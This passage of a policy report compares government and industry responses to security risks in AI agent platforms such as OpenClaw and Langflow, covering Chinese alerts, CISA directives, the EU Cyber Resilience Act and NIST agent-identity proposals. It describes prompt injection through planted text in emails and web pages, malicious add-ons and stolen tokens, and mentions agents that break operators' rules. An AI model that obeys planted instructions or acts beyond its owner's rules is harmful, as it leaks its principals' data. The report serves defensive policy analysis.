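The guide is voluntary. It sets no deadlines or penalties, and its disclaimer describes the material as general. CISA urged organisations to implement it but did not order them to.

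### China's warnings in March 2026

China's public warnings focused on OpenClaw. In an alert issued on 10 March, the country's computer emergency response team, CNCERT, called the program's default security settings "extremely fragile" (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*). CNCERT also noted that the major Chinese cloud companies all offered one-click installation of OpenClaw.

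CNCERT warned of four dangers. One, reported by The Hacker News, is that instructions hidden in a web page could make an agent leak information. Global Times' *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral* (2026) lists the other three: the agent might misinterpret a user's instructions and delete emails or business data, malicious add-ons might steal keys or install backdoors, and attackers might exploit publicly known flaws. CNCERT advised users to tighten network controls, protect their credentials, check where add-ons come from and install updates.

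The next day, the industry ministry's vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts" for OpenClaw users. According to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026), these include using official updates, strictly limiting exposure to the internet and giving the agent as few permissions as possible. The ministry's platform worked on the advice with agent providers and security companies, according to the Chinese text in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!*. The advice covers four settings: offices, software development and maintenance, personal assistants, and financial trading.

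The ministry's platform advises offices to run OpenClaw on its own section of the network, away from essential systems, to keep full logs, and to forbid unapproved copies on internal networks. For software development, it recommends a virtual machine or sandbox, no administrator rights, a list of forbidden commands and human approval for important operations. Much of this matches what the Five Eyes agencies recommended seven weeks later. The Chinese text is shorter and written for one product, so a small company could follow it more easily. It words some points as prohibitions, but the platform published it as recommendations.

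### How strict were the notices to state employers?

Meanwhile, government agencies and state-owned companies were sending their own notices to staff. Bloomberg first reported the notices on 11 March, in an article that The Star republished as *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). They had gone out "in recent days", so some may have preceded CNCERT's public alert.

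Bloomberg's sources said the restrictions varied in strictness. Some notices banned certain employees, including some at state-run banks and government agencies, from installing OpenClaw on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network. One source said a ban also covered the families of military personnel. Other notices only required staff to get approval first. Some required employees who had already installed it to tell their superiors, who could have it checked and perhaps removed.

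Reuters' two sources gave different accounts. One said regulators had told staff at state-owned companies not to deploy OpenClaw, in some cases even on personal devices. The other, from a government agency, said their workplace had warned staff about the risks and advised them not to install it, but had not banned it. Reuters could not establish how widely any ban applied.

The two reports can both be right if employers received or wrote different notices, which seems likely. They differ mainly on government agencies, where Bloomberg's sources described some outright bans and Reuters' only source described advice. All the sources were anonymous, and neither news agency got a reply from the industry ministry or the body that oversees state-owned companies. Later accounts left out much of this uncertainty. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues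 security guidelines*, for example, presents the mixed notices as a single national ban.

Local governments were promoting OpenClaw at the same time. Agencies in cities including Shenzhen and Wuxi offered subsidies worth millions of yuan to companies that built on it, as part of a national plan to spread AI through the economy. A research centre under Shenzhen's health commission held a training session that thousands of people attended. Futian, a district of Shenzhen, had used OpenClaw to build an agent for civil servants' work. Reuters said it was unclear whether the restrictions would end such projects.

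### What followed in China

China's later public guidance dealt more with using OpenClaw safely than with avoiding it. On 22 March, CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China issued guidelines for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers, according to *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026). The central bank also warned about AI in finance.

Huanqiu carried a separate warning to industrial companies that used OpenClaw to help control production. It advised that, in principle, they should not give the program system-level permissions, because a mistaken command could stop a production line or damage equipment. It also warned of a wider attack surface. Outsiders could find an exposed control panel by scanning the internet, match it to one of more than 80 known flaws, and then use the agent to explore the company's internal network. This sequence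 is plausible, but the warning presented it as a risk and did not report an actual attack.

Companies kept selling the software. In March, Tencent launched a version that worked through its chat app WeChat, a desktop version and a one-click installer for phones. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) reports that public enthusiasm faded within a month, mainly because people without technical skills found agents slow, difficult and expensive to set up. The government's warnings may also have contributed.

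### American orders to patch

CISA can issue binding operational directives, which federal civilian agencies must follow. A 2021 directive created CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities and required agencies to fix the listed flaws by set dates. According to SecurityWeek, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced that system with Directive 26-04. In CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), an agency decides how quickly to fix a flaw by answering four questions:

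1. Can outsiders reach the affected system from the internet?
2. Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Would a successful attacker gain total or only partial control of the system?

The deadline depends on the answers to four questions, each with two possible answers, which makes 16 combinations. If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency must fix it within three days and check whether an intruder has already used it, according to CyberScoop. The check matters because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who has already got in. One intruder on VulnCheck's Langflow decoys had set up other hidden connections, which an update to Langflow would probably have left in place.

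CISA gave agencies 180 days, until early December 2026, to meet the new deadlines in full. Its reasons for the order include attackers backed by foreign states and the possibility that AI will shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attack.

An earlier order, Directive 26-02, concerns edge devices that their makers no longer update. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet issued with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that state groups use such firewalls, routers and VPN gateways to enter networks and stay in them. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, agencies had three months to list the affected devices. They have one year to replace those whose support had already ended and 18 months to deal with the rest.

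CISA blamed states for attacks on edge devices, but the Five Eyes guide it joined three months later does not mention states. This difference fits the public record, in which several state campaigns began at edge devices and none is confirmed to have begun on an agent platform.

### Whom the orders bind, and whether they cover agents

Both directives bind only federal civilian agencies. Directive 26-04 excludes national security systems and certain systems run by the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. It doesn't bind contractors directly, but *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that agencies must review their contracts with companies that support or run their systems. CISA encourages other organisations to follow the directives voluntarily. Neither directive therefore binds a power company, a state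 government or a software supplier, though state hackers may target all three.

Directive 26-04 covers agent platforms because it applies to software flaws in general. NIST's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of flaws, describes one in Langflow that let anyone with an account on a server run another user's workflow by supplying its identification number. On a server shared by many colleagues, an intruder with one weak account could act through services that other people had connected. CISA put the flaw on its list on 7 July and gave agencies until 10 July to fix it. Less than two months earlier, it had allowed them two weeks to fix the Langflow flaw linked to MuddyWater.

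Three days is still longer than the roughly 20 hours attackers took to reach Sysdig's Langflow decoys. The three days also start only when CISA lists a flaw. The database received the description of CVE-2026-55255 on 23 June, 17 days before the deadline. For the flaw linked to MuddyWater, the deadline came about six months after publication.

In copies from June, two websites that track software flaws listed hundreds of OpenClaw flaws (680 on Radical Notion and 992 on WatchStack), but neither showed any on CISA's list. VulnCheck's list does include OpenClaw. Under Directive 26-04, an agency still has to assess a flaw that isn't on CISA's list, but it is likely to get more time to fix it.

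The four questions also work poorly for some attacks on agents. One example is the OpenClaw flaw that let attackers steal a login through a malicious link. A copy on an employee's laptop isn't exposed to the internet, CISA judged that attackers couldn't automate the attack, and the flaw wasn't on its list in June. Only the last question, about how much control the attacker gains, might raise the flaw's priority. An agency following the order could probably put off the repair, even though the attack works on copies behind a firewall.

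Directive 26-02 concerns network equipment, so it does not normally apply to agent platforms. However, replacing old firewalls and routers could push some intruders towards agents.

### Warnings from other governments

Singapore has concentrated on how to use OpenClaw safely. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), published on 14 May by the country's media and technology regulator, applies the national framework for governing agents to OpenClaw. CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), published two weeks later by the national cyber security agency, acknowledges the program's "real productivity benefits" but warns of serious risks.

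In March, the Western Australian government's security operations centre (WASOC) warned in *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026) of a flaw that let malicious websites take over a developer's agent. It recommended updating and said it had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw on the state government's networks. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, reported the Chinese restrictions in *Warning for OpenClaw Users* and relayed experts' advice to keep the control panel off the internet, run OpenClaw in a container and download add-ons only from trusted sources.

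Canada and the United States responded differently to CVE-2026-55255. The day after CISA set its three-day deadline, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Langflow security advisory (AV26-670)* (2026) encouraged users to install the necessary updates but set no deadline.

### Where each approach falls short

| Measure | Who must follow it | Software flaws | Planted text | Malicious add-ons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
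| Five Eyes guide | Nobody | Advice to keep components up to date | Advice on filters, limited access and human approval | Advice to use approved tools only |
| China's "six dos and six don'ts" | Nobody, since they are recommendations | Advice on updates and internet exposure | Limited permissions would reduce the damage | Advice on using skill marketplaces |
| Chinese workplace notices | Staff of some agencies, banks and state firms | No risk from OpenClaw if staff obey a ban | Same | Same |
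| Directive 26-04 | US federal civilian agencies | Deadlines as short as three days | No effect | No effect |
| Directive 26-02 | US federal civilian agencies | Replacement of old edge devices only | No effect | No effect |

The advice covers the widest range of attacks, but it works only if people follow it, and following it makes agents less useful. An owner who has to approve each important action may soon turn off the approval requests, as most OpenClaw users reportedly do.

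A ban on agents removes the most valuable targets if staff at ministries and large banks obey it, even when millions of hobbyists ignore it. China's notices may therefore have reduced its exposure to foreign spies more than one would infer from the number of installations. The subsidies had the opposite effect, especially where they led companies to build agents for government offices.

But a ban gives employees who find an agent useful a reason to hide it. Employees told to report installed agents for possible removal may say nothing, or may move the agent to a personal phone that doesn't use the office network. The agent can still hold work messages and passwords there, but the security team no longer knows where it is. No published evidence shows how often this happened in China. Requiring approval first, as some of the notices did, carries less of this risk if managers sometimes say yes,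 because the employer then has a list of agents to protect.

Patch orders set a clear test, because an agency has either installed the fix by the deadline or it hasn't. But they depend on someone cataloguing a flaw and the maker fixing it, so an agency could meet every deadline and still lose data through planted text, a harmful skill or a stolen token. It also can't patch an agent it doesn't know it has. Only the voluntary guide covers these dangers for American agencies, unless an agency has stricter rules of its own.

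### Do organisations do as they are told?

Nobody appears to have measured how many organisations follow the Five Eyes guide or the Chinese recommendations. There is some indirect evidence from China. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) reports that people began selling removal services on resale websites, so some users wanted the program gone. It doesn't show how many users did or whether they worked for the state. At least one university passed on a warning, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, and added that strangers paid to install OpenClaw might also plant malicious software. The warning doesn't show whether students and staff followed the advice.

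The evidence on patching is better, though it isn't specific to agents. The organisations in Verizon's data fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025. Most of these organisations presumably had no obligation to CISA, so the figure mainly shows how organisations respond to the list as advice and doesn't measure how well federal agencies comply.

The new order may be easier for agencies to follow than its three-day deadline suggests. Paubox, a secure email company, reports that CISA analysed one large federal agency and found that only 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days, while 60% could wait until the next system upgrade. If other agencies are similar, their staff could concentrate on a small number of urgent repairs. CISA does not appear to have published results for agent platforms such as Langflow or n8n, so it is unclear whether this would work for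 them.

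## What is proposed for the makers of agent software, and would it help?

The guides and patch orders described so far leave most of the work to the organisations that run agents. But an organisation can't install a fix that nobody has written, and many owners never change an unsafe default setting, so other proposals concern the makers and distributors of agent software. A European Union law binds many of them, while the United States relies on voluntary standards.

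### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act entered into force in December 2024 and takes effect in stages. It covers "products with digital elements", a broad range that includes connected devices and software applications, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance to support implementation of the Cyber Resilience Act*. *CRA Countdown*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the Act applies to any company that makes, imports or distributes such products for the EU market, wherever the company is based.

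Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the flaw or incident and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, and within a month for an incident. The maker files through a single online platform, and the report goes to a national incident response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team then alerts its counterparts in other countries where the product is available.

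Such reports could shorten delays like the nearly four months between VulnCheck's and CISA's listings of the Langflow flaw linked to MuddyWater. But the new rule can't stop attackers who move as fast as those who reached Sysdig's Langflow decoys about 20 hours after the developers' advisory. Even if Langflow's makers had noticed the first attempt immediately, a warning 44 hours after the advisory would have met the deadline.

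State hackers might also want to read the reports. In October 2023, dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that the Act would create a store of information about unpatched flaws that spies could steal and governments could misuse. The final law lets a national team delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances, but the maker must still file it, even if no fix exists.

The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. They cover a product's planning, design, development and maintenance, as Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* explains. Makers will have to assess the product's risks, ship it with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates, usually for at least five years. They must also keep a list of its software components. Products that comply carry the CE mark. Fines for breaking the main rules can reach €15 million or 2.5%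 of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Some products, such as firewalls, need an outside assessment. The Act has no such category specifically for AI agents, so most agent makers will probably assess their own products.

The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A model's tendency to follow instructions planted in text it reads could fit that definition. If it does, probably no current agent could meet the rule against known exploitable vulnerabilities, so the authorities may well read the rule more narrowly.

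Makers may object that the Act will slow them down. A manufacturer that changed its code as fast as OpenClaw's developers do would have to keep its risk assessment and component list up to date. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) points out that a substantial change to a product can also trigger new obligations. Security fixes usually don't count as substantial changes, so the Act should delay them less than new features.

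Products that went on sale before December 2027 are exempt from the main duties unless their makers substantially change them later. The Act therefore won't do much about an old n8n server that its owner has forgotten.

### A free project and a commercial one

The Act exempts open-source software that is not supplied as part of a commercial activity, to protect volunteers. A free download can still be commercial if the maker earns money from related services, according to *Open source software*, a guide by the compliance vendor Sorena. Accepting donations without intending to make a profit does not make a project commercial.

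The Act also places lighter duties on open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but the authorities can't fine them. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says that stewards must report exploited flaws and severe incidents to the extent that they are involved in a product's development. This duty starts on 11 December 2027, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

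OpenClaw's foundation looks like a steward because it is a non-profit that gives its program away, and companies such as Microsoft and Xiaomi build products on the code. As a steward, it would not have to turn the sandbox on by default. If it began selling a hosted version, it would probably become a manufacturer with the full duties.

Companies that sell products built on OpenClaw's code already count as manufacturers under the Act. From December 2027 they will have to check the components they use and tell the maintainers about any flaws they find. The Act will therefore protect people who buy an assistant based on OpenClaw more than people who download OpenClaw directly, although the foundation may receive useful bug reports.

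The German company n8n sells paid plans and offers a free edition that people run on their own servers. Its licence restricts commercial reuse, so the open-source exemption probably doesn't apply, and n8n would have to meet the Act's full requirements for both editions. A service that customers use only through a web browser usually falls under a different EU law, NIS2. But according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the Act covers a maker's servers if the product couldn't work without them. An agent with a desktop application and a model on the maker's servers might therefore fall under both laws.

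The European Commission adopted guidance on these boundaries in July 2026, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted Guidance on implementation of Cyber Resilience Act* describes as non-binding. An industry coalition still objects to the overlap with NIS2, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*. It also complains that the guidance has no exemption from steward status for organisations that give a project only incidental help. A company that lends an engineer to a small project might stop to avoid becoming a steward, which could make the project less secure.

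Many makers may not know about these duties. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by two open-source organisations in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, a higher share than the year before. Greenbone sells security products, so it has a reason to stress the figure. The survey also wasn't specific to agent makers.

### What NIST asked, and what it has published

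Most American work on standards for agents goes through the standards institute NIST and its AI centre, CAISI. In January, NIST (2026) published CAISI's request for information on how to measure and improve agents' security, including their protection against hijacking and backdoors. In February, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promised voluntary guidelines, support for open protocols and research on agent identity.

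More than 80 substantive responses came in. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), found that the most common request was to extend NIST's existing frameworks instead of creating new ones. Respondents broadly agreed that planted text was the greatest threat and that a model's own resistance to it was not enough. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others wanted at least one check in ordinary program code outside the model. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network proposed a public catalogue of AI vulnerabilities, which could record weaknesses that current flaw catalogues leave out.

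CAISI's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats and that security worries are holding back adoption. Many respondents sell the kind of product they recommended, so their agreement is better evidence of what the industry would accept than of what works.

By early December, NIST had also published two posts on agent identity and, with the NSA and CISA, a list of practices for handling incidents. It still plans to publish a practice guide with tested example systems. Some of the published documents say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because a September executive order changed the official term. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that CAISI was renamed CAISSI for the same reason.

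### Giving each agent an identity

The most developed American proposal would stop agents from using their owners' logins. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked how companies should identify agents, limit their permissions and record their actions. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST then published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

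Suppose the owner of the small firm again asks her agent to find a supplier's last invoice and query the price. Under a system of this kind, the request might go as follows:

1. The firm has registered the agent under its own identity and linked it to the owner, so the mail service can tell the agent's actions from hers.
2. A program separate from the model checks what the owner may do and what the task requires.
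3. That program issues a token for this task only. The token lets the agent read the supplier's messages and send the supplier one reply, and it expires after ten minutes.
4. The mail service checks each of the agent's requests against the token and refuses anything else.
5. If the agent also needs to make a payment, the owner must approve it in a way that the agent can't imitate, such as by touching a security key.
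6. The services record who made the request, which agent acted, what the owner approved and what the agent did, in a log that the agent can't alter.

Much of the technology already exists. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes two extensions of the OAuth standard for tokens. One records both the person and the agent in a token, and the other can limit a token to a single action on a single item. A third extension ties a token to a secret key held by the agent's software, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

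If an email from the supplier contains hidden instructions to forward the owner's last ten invoices to a stranger, the model may still try to send them, but the mail service will block the message. The system protects less well against an intruder who has taken over the supplier's mailbox. The token allows a reply to that address, which could contain anything the agent has read. In PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*, the security executive Pankit Desai makes the same general point that a manipulated agent can do something unintended without exceeding its permissions.

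Tokens tied to a key would also have hindered the Drift intruders, who stole tokens and used them from their own machines. Such tokens would have helped less while the intruders were still inside Drift's cloud systems, because the intruders might have been able to use the keys there too. State hackers have also attacked identity systems directly, as in 2023, when a Chinese group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge tokens and read senior American officials' email. A service that issued tokens to every agent in a ministry would be a similarly attractive target.

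Narrow permissions suit a fixed task better than an open-ended one. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can set the minimum permissions for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. An agent with too few permissions will keep asking for more, and NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without thinking.

The proposal also suits companies better than home users. NIST first planned to work only on agents inside companies. Its ten principles do cover consumers, but NIST accepts that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten. An OpenClaw user can bypass the system by giving the agent her own passwords, and NIST expects people to keep doing this unless the secure method is also the easy one.

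Reliable identities would make it easier for large companies to exclude agents they don't like. Amazon recently blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, from buying on its site, partly because Muse did not identify itself, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals*. Amazon asks agents to announce themselves with a line of text, which is weak proof of identity. Stronger proof would help Amazon keep out impostors, but it would also help Amazon recognise and refuse a rival's agent.

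Wallsten and Oh Lam are more concerned about who designs the standard. Several companies want NIST to build on their approach, and the company whose approach is chosen could gain a lasting advantage. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that one company could dictate the whole framework now, because the respondents come from many parts of the industry.

### Safer defaults and signed skills

The Computing Community Consortium, which speaks for computing researchers, asked NIST to create incentives for makers to build in security from the start. Cognition AI, which makes coding agents, wants agents to run in virtual machines instead of containers, because containers share the core of the host's operating system. A virtual machine would probably have made it harder for IBM's testers to get from the bug-fixing agent, which ran in a container, into the provider's other systems.

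Safer defaults help because owners don't have to do anything. Langflow's stricter browser settings, for instance, remove one of the three weaknesses in CVE-2025-34291. But an agent in a sealed virtual machine can't edit its owner's documents until the owner shares them, and an impatient owner may share the whole disk. Small makers may also struggle with the cost. ACT, an association of app developers, told CAISI that guidance could exclude small makers if it assumes the resources of the largest cloud companies.

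The main proposals for add-ons are vetting and signing. ClawHub has proposed signatures, and the OpenID Foundation recommended signed metadata to CAISI, but a signature doesn't show that a skill is harmless. Strict vetting would catch more malicious skills, but it would also give the marketplace's operator more control over what people can publish. When scanners wrongly blocked harmless skills, much of the harm would fall on hobbyists.

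The Cyber Resilience Act may do little about skills. It defines software as computer code, and most of the skills that Liu and colleagues studied contained no scripts. A plain text file with instructions for an agent to upload a spreadsheet might not count as a product under the Act. Many skills are also free and non-commercial, which may exclude them too. The Act should help more with code packages. A manufacturer that keeps the required list of components could quickly check whether its agent included a package such as LiteLLM and warn its customers.

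### Reporting incidents

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* set out ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government and anyone affected. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and concern agents that break their operators' rules without anyone telling them to.

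National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by planted text fall outside this definition, because the agencies regard them as instructed by the attacker. The distinction is reasonable, since an attack on an agent is an ordinary security incident and procedures for those already exist. However, Anthropic and Microsoft both told CAISI that the existing procedures don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. If a company's hijacked assistant sent mail to a spy, it might be that neither set of instructions quite fits.

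In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga criticises the practices for not including tokens and permissions among the systems to monitor. His firm has an interest in the subject, but the Drift case supports his criticism, because Salesforce's logs helped customers trace the stolen tokens. He also says OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of an incident involving one of its agents. The European deadline for an early warning is one day, though it applies to flaws and incidents in products on the market.

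Mandatory reports could also show how often intruders get in through agent platforms, which nobody can currently measure. The Cyber Resilience Act may produce some of this evidence, but makers report to authorities, who don't have to publish the details.

### Making careless makers pay

The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed making companies liable for insecure software, with protection for those that followed good practice, but no such law was passed during that administration. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect voluntary standards to have some of the same effect, because American courts are likely to use a published NIST standard to judge whether a company was negligent. Insurers and government buyers may also require companies to follow it.

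The EU has gone further with a new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective software, even if the victim can't prove carelessness. Open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, which removes much of the legal risk for volunteers. Small companies may still have to buy expensive insurance or drop risky features.

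Liability law is poorly suited to espionage. The directive lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted private data, so a ministry could not use it to claim for copied mail. Under any such law, the victim must also discover the theft and link it to a particular product, which is hard when the intruder has stayed hidden for years.

### How each measure would affect the three ways in

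| Measure | Software flaws | Planted text | Add-ons | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | Would stop some unsafe defaults; would miss old copies and non-commercial projects | Might limit the damage; can't make models immune | Would help trace packages; may miss text-only skills | Past attacks used faults the Act forbids, but the duties haven't started |
| Reports of exploited flaws | Would warn later victims; would miss the first ones | Unclear whether it counts as a flaw | Would cover tampered product releases; may miss skills | Attacks on Langflow decoys began within a day |
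| Agent identity | Would reduce what a thief gains; wouldn't repair the server | Would stop actions outside the task; would miss misuse within it | Would restrict a malicious skill, unless it can use the owner's login | The Drift thefts show the danger of copied tokens; no field results |
| Safer defaults | Would close open panels and weak settings; would miss new flaws | A sandbox would limit damage; would miss leaks through allowed services | Same as for planted text | Langflow's and OpenClaw's repairs; IBM's tests |
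| Vetting and signing | No effect | No effect on emails or web pages | Would stop many fakes; would miss instructions fetched later | Scanner tests and harmful skills that passed ClawHub's checks |
| Liability | Might encourage earlier fixes | Might encourage tighter limits | Might encourage checks by sellers | No direct evidence for agents |

The evidence is strongest for safer defaults, because researchers have identified particular settings that made attacks possible. Agent identity looks more promising against planted text than most of the other measures, but this judgement is based on how the system should work.

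NIST plans to demonstrate its identity principles in company and consumer settings. A demonstration in which every agent behaves as intended would show only that the system is usable. To test whether it could resist state hackers, NIST would need to let skilled attackers make many attempts and adapt to its defences, as Nasr's team did.
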